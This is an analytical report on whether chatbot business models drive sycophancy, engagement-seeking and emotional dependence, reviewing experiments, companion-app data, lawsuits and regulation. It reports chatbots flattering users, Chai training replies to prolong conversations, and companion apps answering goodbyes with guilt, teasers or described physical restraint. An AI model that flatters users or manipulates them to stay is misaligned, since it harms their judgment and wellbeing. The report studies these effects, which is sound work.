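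On decisions with no correct answer, the baseline chatbot made people more certain of their choice by 0.12 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic one by 0.19. Yet people who used the more sycophantic chatbot rated the conversation as slightly less useful. So a chatbot can make people more confident without making them want to return to it.

### Why flattery did less damage than expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also measured how the chatbots affected people's decisions. They compared participants who leaned in opposite directions, for example towards sending the stranger a lot or a little. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, talking to a chatbot should widen that gap.

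The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations and reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot had no measurable effect on the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen it.

Their explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it. In a simple model, the chatbot receives a piece of information and slants it towards each user's view. The user subtracts the slant she expects and then averages what remains with her own opinion. The change in the gap between two users with opposite views is

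change in gap = *w* × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

where *w* is the weight users give to the advice, β is the actual slant, β̄ is the slant they expect and Δμ is the gap before they ask.

Suppose one person thinks a used car is worth $12,000 and another thinks $8,000. The chatbot's own estimate is $10,000, but it adds $1,000 for the first person and subtracts $1,000 for the second. Both people expect this and correctly infer the $10,000 estimate. If each then gives that estimate and their own equal weight, they end up at $11,000 and $9,000, which halves the gap between them despite the flattery.

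Now suppose the chatbot slants its answers by $3,000 but users still expect a slant of $1,000. They hear $13,000 and $7,000, correct these to $12,000 and $8,000, and stay where they started. This resembles what happened with the more sycophantic chatbot. Users who expect no flattery are worse off than users who expect the right amount. For them, even a slant of $1,000 leaves the gap at $3,000 instead of $2,000.

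The model also fits a difference between frequent and less frequent users. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among those who used it less often. Frequent users may have learned how much praise to ignore, although they probably differ from less frequent users in other ways too.

If people learn to expect flattery, companies gain less from using it to make their advice seem good, because praise that everyone expects carries no information. But the model covers only what people believe, and people can enjoy a compliment even when they know it is automatic. The model also fits Cheng and colleagues' experiments less well, because people discount praise only if they suspect bias, and the participants described the approving chatbot as objective.

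### What companies supply

If competition rewarded ever more flattery, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Each of the 30 decisions had two messages, one leaning each way. Another language model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

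The average model was about as sycophantic as the baseline chatbot, and the more sycophantic experimental version was well beyond what companies sell. Sycophancy showed no upward trend over time. In an earlier version of the comparison, which covered 54 models from eight companies, every model raised more supporting than opposing arguments. That comparison also showed a slight increase in sycophancy after 2024, which could easily have been chance. At that rate, models would have needed about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experimental version.

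This is good evidence that companies aren't competing to flatter users. Adding one sentence made a model much more sycophantic, so companies could have done the same with almost no effort if they had thought it would win them users.

The flat trend is weaker evidence that demand has no effect. In the earlier comparison, the first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy would rise early and then level off if companies had already given users about as much validation as they wanted. The spread of preference training could have produced the same pattern, because raters slightly favour agreement. Since April 2025, companies have also had to worry about embarrassment and lawsuits, so the trend could be flat because their caution has offset user demand.

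Conlon and Schwardmann also tested the models outside the products that most people use, with their own instructions to have a friendly conversation and keep replies short. They found that ChatGPT itself gave similar answers to the opening messages, but first replies to new users don't reflect memory or long conversations, both of which can make a chatbot more agreeable. A comparison by release date could also miss a short-lived update such as HH.

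### Do companies that sell ads supply more?

Comparing companies would test the business-model hypothesis better than looking at a trend. Conlon and Schwardmann's charts mark which company made each model, but the paper gives no averages by company and does not group companies by how they earn money. It therefore cannot show whether companies that depend on advertising make more sycophantic models.

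Sycophancy is common under very different business models. The eight companies in the earlier comparison included Meta and Google, which earn most of their revenue from ads, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which had built their chatbot businesses on subscriptions and sales to other companies. They also included DeepSeek and Mistral, which release many of their models for anyone to download. All eight companies' models tended to side with the user.

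Cheng and colleagues found much the same in 11 models from a similar group of companies. When asked for personal advice, the models were 48% more likely than human advisers to endorse what users had done or planned to do. This figure covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such replies to fewer than a third of the 3,027 questions.

Their most quoted result is less convincing. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models could answer only that the poster was or was not at fault, so random guessing would have sided with the poster 50% of the time. The figure shows that the models were poor at predicting the community's judgment, but it doesn't by itself show that they were flattering anyone.

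Even averages for each company would not show whether advertising caused the differences between them. Meta's models differ from Anthropic's in size, age and training data, as well as in who pays for them. Google makes most of its advertising money from other products, and a developer who pays to use one of its models sees no ads. A fair test of advertising would compare versions of one company's chatbot with and without ads over the same period.

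### A preferred level of validation

The results of the two sets of experiments seem to conflict. Participants in one wanted to go back to the flattering chatbot, while those in the other slightly preferred the less flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest the results can be reconciled because existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best.

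Suppose people like a chatbot less the further it is from that point, and that the loss grows with the square of the distance:

loss = (*s* − *s\**)²

Here *s* is the percentage of the chatbot's arguments that support the user, and *s\** is the percentage the user likes best. In a hypothetical example, *s\** is 65 and only 10% of a harsh critic's arguments support the user.

| Chatbot | Supporting arguments | Distance from the preferred level | Loss |
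|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh critic | 10% | 55 | 3,025 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 3 | 9 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 12 | 144 |

People with this taste can produce both results. They would strongly prefer an ordinary chatbot to the critic, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and slightly prefer it to the more sycophantic version, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's.

The experiments do not show that today's chatbots are at the preferred level. If the curve is symmetrical, a preference for 62% over 77% means only that the best level is below about 70%. It could be 65% or 50%, and if it is 50%, a company could attract users by flattering them less. To find out, researchers would have to test a chatbot that is less agreeable than current ones without being hostile, perhaps one that raises as many arguments against the user's view as for it, which neither team did.

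If users have a preferred level of sycophancy, competition should move companies towards that level and no further. But the level people like best may not be good for them. Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot endorsed people about as often as commercial models do, yet it left them less willing to make amends than the critical chatbot did. If users are content with that much approval, a company that reduces it risks losing some of them, however it makes its money. Competition may therefore do more to keep sycophancy from falling than to increase it.

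OpenAI's experience fits this weaker version of the argument. Users complained that HH was too flattering and that GPT-5 was too cold, though they also objected to GPT-5 for other reasons.

### Where the average may mislead

How much sycophancy users prefer probably depends on the question. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, and participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment could earn $3 for getting close to it. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister has no answer to check against and may badly want to hear that she behaved well. Conversations about relationships are common. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite.

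Conlon and Schwardmann's data weakly support this. On decisions with a moral side, such as sharing money, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between opposing groups by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 on other decisions. The first figure is too small to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two could also be due to chance. Participants were less interested in consulting the chatbot about moral decisions than about complex ones or ones with a correct answer. That is reassuring about the tasks in the experiment, but none of them involved a participant's own family or friends. The researchers say that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is at stake.

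Both teams measured people's reactions after one short conversation at a time, but a subscriber may talk to the same chatbot for months and might come to find the praise irritating or to rely on it. No experiment on this scale has varied flattery for long enough to measure its effect on renewals, the result that matters most to a company selling subscriptions.

Users also differ in whether they like sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, written between July and December 2025. Many users found the praise annoying and wanted the chatbot to get to the point. One user who was planning a start-up with ChatGPT tested it with bad business ideas, and it kept agreeing. Others asked Claude or Gemini the same questions they had asked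 ChatGPT, or instructed ChatGPT to be more critical.

These users notice the flattery, look for alternatives and sometimes find one, as a defender of competition would hope. But Noshin and colleagues also found people who went looking for validation, often because they were isolated, coping with trauma or struggling with their mental health. The researchers collected posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so their sample heavily overrepresents people who had noticed it and can't be used to estimate the size of either group.

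Even if users on average don't want more flattery, a minority may want a lot of it, and a freemium company earns its subscription revenue from a minority of its users. If people who want constant validation are much more likely than others to pay, a company could profit from supplying it even if they are a small group and most users would find it tiresome.

A company also doesn't have to give everyone the same chatbot. It can offer a choice of personalities, as OpenAI does, or let the model adapt to what each person seems to like, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to do. It could also build a separate product for people who want a chatbot that always takes their side.

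## How do companion apps keep users talking and paying?

Companion apps are close to that separate product. People usually open ChatGPT to get something done and can stop once it is done, while people who open Replika or Character.AI want the conversation itself, which has no natural end. If companies seek engagement even without advertisers, it should be easiest to see in these apps.

### What the apps charge for

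Replika is the closest to a clean test. It offers a free companion and sells a subscription that unlocks voice calls, role-play and relationship modes, according to Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*. AppGoblin's *Replika* estimates that all of the Android app's revenue comes from in-app purchases and none from ads. In Kahn's (2023) *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, the company reported 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers, and Fortune (2024) gave the same numbers. By those numbers, one in four active users was paying, compared with about one in eighteen of ChatGPT's weekly users in February 2026.

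Replika now advertises more than 42 million users, but that presumably includes everyone who ever signed up. AppGoblin estimates that the Android app has about 273,000 monthly users. Sacra estimates annual revenue of $24 million to $30 million, or only $4 to $5 a month for each of the 500,000 subscribers.

Character.AI had a much larger audience, but a much smaller share of it paid. In early 2024, about 20 million people a month used it to talk to characters written mostly by other users. A subscription costs $9.99 a month, according to Sacra's *Character.AI*. Subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month, according to a court declaration by chief executive Colin Adams, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That is equivalent to about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of the 2024 audience. Character.AI introduced ads in mid-2025, so only its earlier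 history is evidence about ad-free chatbots.

Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* estimates that Chai, which also offers a range of characters, brings in about $40 million a year. Chai carried ads in 2025, as did two similar apps, PolyBuzz and Talkie, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). None of the three is therefore a clean test of whether ad-free chatbots avoid the harms blamed on advertising.

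Elon Musk's company xAI added companions to its Grok chatbot in July 2025, at first for subscribers paying $30 a month. The best known is an anime character called Ani. As the user talks to her, an affection score rises, as it might in a video game, and unlocks more intimate behaviour. But it is hard to treat Ani as the product of a company indifferent to advertising, because xAI had already merged with X, a social network that sells ads, and Musk said in August that Grok would carry them too.

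### Too much conversation for a flat price

Character.AI's problem was that its users talked a great deal, mostly for free. Sacra reports that the service handled over a billion queries a day, which is about 50 for each of its 20 million monthly users. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its best month of subscription revenue would have covered only a fifth of the monthly computing cost in 2024.

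A company in this position can limit use or find a way to earn money from it. Character.AI added ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company had its users' attention before it turned to ads to help cover the cost of serving them, whereas under the business-model hypothesis, companies seek attention because they sell ads.

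Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. They may have been counting on ads even then, but they could also have expected subscriptions or a sale to a larger company, and the valuation alone can't show which.

### How Chai selected replies that kept people talking

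Chai is one of the few companies that have published experiments on making their product harder to leave. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to build chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". The models are now very old, but the method is simple and would work with newer ones.

1. The researchers took GPT-J, a small open model, and trained it further on novels. Ordinary dialogue had made it bland.
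2. They collected 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and labelled the replies automatically. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. In another, it counted if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply.
3. They trained a second, smaller model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. This is a reward model like those used in preference training, except that nobody had been asked which reply was better.
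4. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Suppose a user writes that it is getting late. One draft reply is a simple good night, with a 20% predicted chance of two more messages from her. Another is a hint at a secret, with a 60% chance. Under the first labelling rule, the app sends the hint. It would do this whether she was glad to stay up or regretted it the next morning, because the label records only that she kept writing.

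Irvine and colleagues then gave groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
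| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to about 13. The paper's abstract links this gain to conversations up to 70% longer, but conversations were 16.8% longer in the test that measured retention.

The first two rows matter most for the question of advertising. The replies that prolonged conversations the most did the least to bring people back. A company that sells ads by the minute has some use for longer conversations, while one that depends on renewals should prefer replies that bring people back, since return visits are a signal closer to satisfaction. Switching from ads to subscriptions could therefore improve what a companion app optimises for. But the app would still optimise for return visits, and the combined model, which also made conversations longer,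 retained the most people.

Some of the gain probably came from better writing. GPT-J often wrote poor replies, and a filter that removed them would have pleased almost anyone. Irvine and colleagues did not ask users how they felt, so the rest of the gain could reflect either enjoyment or compulsion.

They found that data mattered more than model size. Training the reward model on ten times as many replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added five. So an app with millions of talkative users is well placed to learn how to keep them.

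### What the apps say when users try to leave

De Freitas and colleagues studied the moment when users leave a chatbot conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye. On Flourish, a wellness app, 11.5% of 20,810 conversations contained a farewell, and in some of their data, more than half of the longest conversations did. Saying goodbye signals that a user is about to leave and gives the app a chance to respond.

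The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving, with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app, and two people judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative.

| App | Carried ads at the time | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
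| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included it would be 31%.

Replika and Character.AI carried no ads, but they still tried to stop users from leaving after more than a quarter of goodbyes. This is clear engagement-seeking that ad revenue can't have funded. The average rate was higher for the three apps with ads (43%) than for those two (29%), as the business-model hypothesis predicts. But the difference means little with only five apps, especially since Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate. Chai had also published a method for prolonging conversations, so either it had changed its models since 2023 or that kind of training doesn't necessarily make a chatbot discourage users from leaving.

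Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a social purpose, and at the time it sold no premium extras either. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave, but it doesn't show which of Flourish's differences from the other apps was responsible.

The word "manipulative" also implies a plan, and the study provides no evidence of one. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover will object when the user leaves. A language model can learn that behavior from fiction without any instruction from the company. This explanation is less convincing for Replika, which offers a single companion created by the company itself.

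### Does it work?

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read replies from an imaginary app, either the same manipulative ones or a different neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

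| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
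| Grabs the user by the arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

A sixth type, in which the companion ignored the goodbye and kept talking, made up 3% of manipulative replies in the apps and was not part of the experiments. The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could fall under more than one type.

Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but this sounds larger than it is because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

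Statistical tests linked users' extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many people kept replying out of politeness. One participant, after the companion described grabbing them, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

The last column matters more to a company that sells subscriptions. Guilt and physical restraint kept people talking for less than an extra minute and left them much more inclined to quit. The promise of one more thing kept them talking longest and didn't measurably increase their inclination to quit, even though they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A subscription company that tested its replies carefully would therefore have reason to drop the guilt and keep the teaser. ChatGPT's replies also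 ended with similar teasers, such as "You'll never believe…", which OpenAI reduced in March 2026.

The apps De Freitas and colleagues tested often used guilt, which suggests that nobody had optimised their goodbyes much. The experiments may also underestimate the effect of guilt, because the participants were paid strangers who had met the companion about fifteen minutes earlier. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find guilt much harder to ignore. A third experiment found that the teaser worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but that range is too narrow to show whether a long relationship changes the effect. The researchers also did not follow anyone long enough to see whether a manipulative goodbye makes people more or less likely to renew.

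### Replika and the price of intimacy

The evidence from Replika's history covers a longer period but is less controlled. In 2020 the app ran on OpenAI's technology and was growing quickly in popularity during the pandemic. Artem Rodichev, Replika's head of AI in 2020, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual conversations were common.

Replika started charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". His colleague Gretchen Krueger tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some staff thought Replika should lose access to OpenAI's technology, while others argued that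 adults should be free to do as they liked. The companies stopped working together, and OpenAI then banned adult content in 2021.

None of this involved an advertiser. This kind of paywall charges people for the part of the relationship they find hardest to give up, so the more attached they are, the more likely they are to pay. Replika's users were already attached when they encountered the charge, as were the subscribers who paid to get GPT-4o back five years later.

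In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Later that month, Replika removed erotic role-play. Users reacted with something like grief, according to earlier research cited by De Freitas and colleagues. The company later restored the feature for existing subscribers, according to Robo Rhythms' *My Replika Review After Months of Real Use*. By July it had also launched Blush, a separate app for romantic and sexual chat.

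Replika's existing subscribers were the most attached to the feature and were already paying for it, so restoring it for them was both the kindest response and the most profitable. It is unclear which mattered more. Romance remained central to the product. Roughly half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions, according to research by De Freitas described in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

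### Character.AI in court

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that long, intimate conversations with the app's characters led to his suicide. Other families brought similar cases, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. The parties had settled by early 2026, so no court has ruled on whether the chatbot caused the death.

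Character.AI had no ads until mid-2025, months after Garcia sued. Any problems with the app Setzer used therefore did not come from ad revenue, except possibly through plans the company or its investors had to run ads later.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat, its main product, for users under 18 by 25 November. This is the clearest case so far of a chatbot company giving up engagement. The company acted after lawsuits and pressure from regulators, at a time when it badly needed revenue. The threat of liability can evidently outweigh a company's wish to keep people talking, at least when the users are children and the alleged harm is death.

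Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the filings, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and in August it was still losing $8–9 million a month.

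Forty attorneys general asked the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They said characters had posed as licensed professionals and encouraged children to hide content from their parents. On 2 December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid worth over $32 million, according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer intends to keep the app running but will not receive the accounts of users under 18. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and certain legal claims. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

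The app comes with 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the winning bid values each one at about $1.50. Investors had valued OpenAI at about $940 per weekly user in March. An account is worth less than a weekly user, and a bankrupt company sells cheaply, but the gap is still enormous. People's attention is worth little to a company that can't earn more from it than it spends on the conversations.

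### Rules aimed at the design

Regulators have mostly written rules for how companion chatbots behave, regardless of whether users or advertisers pay for them. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm to children. The seven were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Some were advertising businesses, while others then relied mainly on subscriptions and investment. The inquiry is a study and carries no penalties itself, but the commission can use such studies in later cases.

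New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a way to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours of continued conversation that they are not talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026. It also requires a plan for dealing with suicidal users. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

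Neither law prohibits companions from pleading with users to stay. An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. Reminders are a weak substitute, because a person can close a pop-up and keep talking, and the conversations in De Freitas and colleagues' study had lasted minutes when the companion began to object to the user leaving.

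In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would forbid providers from designing them to create dependence or replace people's social lives. The rules would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would have to offer an easy way out and stop promptly when the user asks to leave. Of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, only Flourish consistently let users leave without resistance.

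## Does heavy chatbot use cause emotional dependence?

Some people rely on chatbots for comfort or company and find it hard to stop. But people who are already lonely or unwell may be more drawn to chatbots, so this reliance alone doesn't show that chatbots made them dependent. Researchers can show that use causes dependence only by comparing people who use a chatbot with similar people who use it less or not at all. They also have to compare people who use different versions of the chatbot to show that its design is responsible. This second comparison matters most for the business-model hypothesis, because a company's source of revenue affects users mainly through the product it builds.

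### How many users are dependent?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The attachment OpenAI looked for, such as an exclusive bond that crowds out relationships or obligations, is close to emotional dependence.

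ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The two groups overlap, and both would be larger over a whole year, since a weekly count misses people who were affected only in other weeks.

OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially and that its detection system produces false positives. When signs are this rare, even a tiny error rate can produce a large share of false flags. Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users, or 0.05%, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 240,000 wrongly. The total would be 0.07% of users, but more than four in ten flags would be wrong and the detector would miss 80,000 people who show signs.

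Outsiders can't check how large OpenAI's errors are. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, recommend caution about any such percentage produced by using a language model to read conversations, partly because people use euphemisms for suicide. Automated detection also relies only on what people type, so it can miss someone who has stopped calling friends but never mentions it.

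Even a perfect count would not show how ChatGPT affected these people. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and among 800 million people, some will have symptoms in any given week.

An earlier study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at heavy users. It surveyed users of ChatGPT's voice mode and received 4,076 replies, including 1,743 from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. People could ignore the survey, which appeared as a pop-up on the website, so the replies may not represent even voice users well.

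Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Among about 6,000 power users, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and for a few people some cues appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would therefore be a poor guide to the people most at risk.

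### The 28-day trial

The same team ran an experiment, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. They recruited 2,539 people and gave them ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation: personal topics such as gratitude, impersonal topics such as history, or whatever the participant liked. This made nine combinations.

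Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. People who talked for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they socialised less.

That link doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm. Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week, so she starts talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night, sees less of the friends she shared with her partner and feels lonelier. In the data, she would look the same as someone made lonely by heavy use.

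Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' earlier scores, which helps account for people who were lonely from the start but not for people whose lives changed during the trial. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so the adjustment could hide any dependence that formed in the first few days. A direct test would randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

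The trial seems to offer better evidence about design, since the researchers did assign the voice. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage faded with heavier use. But the engaging voice also led people to talk longer, for an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer conversations cause dependence, comparing people at equal times leaves out the dependence the voice caused by extending conversations. It also compares different kinds of people, because six minutes a day is ordinary with the engaging voice, but someone who types for that long is keener than the average text user.

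Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the end of the holidays could have caused the drop.

### Does talking to a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Companion apps may help some of the people who depend on them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a set of studies, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. User reviews of companion apps also suggested that the apps relieve loneliness, though people who dislike an app may delete it without writing a review. Julian De Freitas, who worked on these studies and also studied how the apps respond to goodbyes, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots aimed at especially lonely groups, such as young men and the elderly, would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

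Other trials with a comparison group have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-semester students. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another talked to a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the one-sentence journal, which was a weak comparison.

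*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a commercial companion app does harm. The researchers assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, Replika had made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships overall. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a small effect. Critics also worry about much heavier use than ten minutes a day, but it would be hard to justify asking people to spend hours a day with a companion to see whether they became dependent.

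The evidence on older adults is too limited to support firm conclusions. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants. The average result favoured the technology but was so imprecise that it was compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* cites a 12-week study of 50 older people with chronic pain, in which loneliness fell among participants who followed an enhanced routine with a voice assistant. Both groups used the assistant, so the study compared two routines and can't show whether having an assistant helps.

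The largest randomised trials of chatbots from 2025 and 2026 lasted three or four weeks, and the earlier studies that Guingrich and Graziano discuss lasted no more than five. A friendship or an addiction can take much longer to develop.

### Making the chatbot warmer

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the effects of chatbot design. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one chatbot that differed in how much they tried to form a relationship with the user, for example by claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

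The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and they found a direction in those numbers, *v*, that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They then changed the model's internal state, *h*, while it was writing:

new *h* = *h* + λ*v*

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer, and negative values make it colder and more formal. The five versions had λ values from −1 to +1, and the table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

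| Outcome | Effect of the warm versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the conversations were | +7.4 |
| How helpful they were | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling that the chatbot understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Random assignment means the design caused these differences. But they are modest, and they probably overstate the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer, because the comparison is with a deliberately cold one.

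People also grew tired of the warmth. They rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, especially with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a habit that someone wants more even as they enjoy it less.

To see how common this was, the researchers sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen. About 23% liked it less but felt sadder to leave, a pattern that does not amount to a diagnosis of addiction. Random drift in the ratings would have put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible groups, so the difference between the randomised groups is more informative. Warm versions produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used them,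 or about four percentage points. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, there was one extra case for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold version.

The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more after a conversation, but had no measurable effect on emotional or social health after a month. This may help explain why findings on loneliness seem to conflict, since a chatbot can comfort someone briefly without changing how lonely they are in the longer term.

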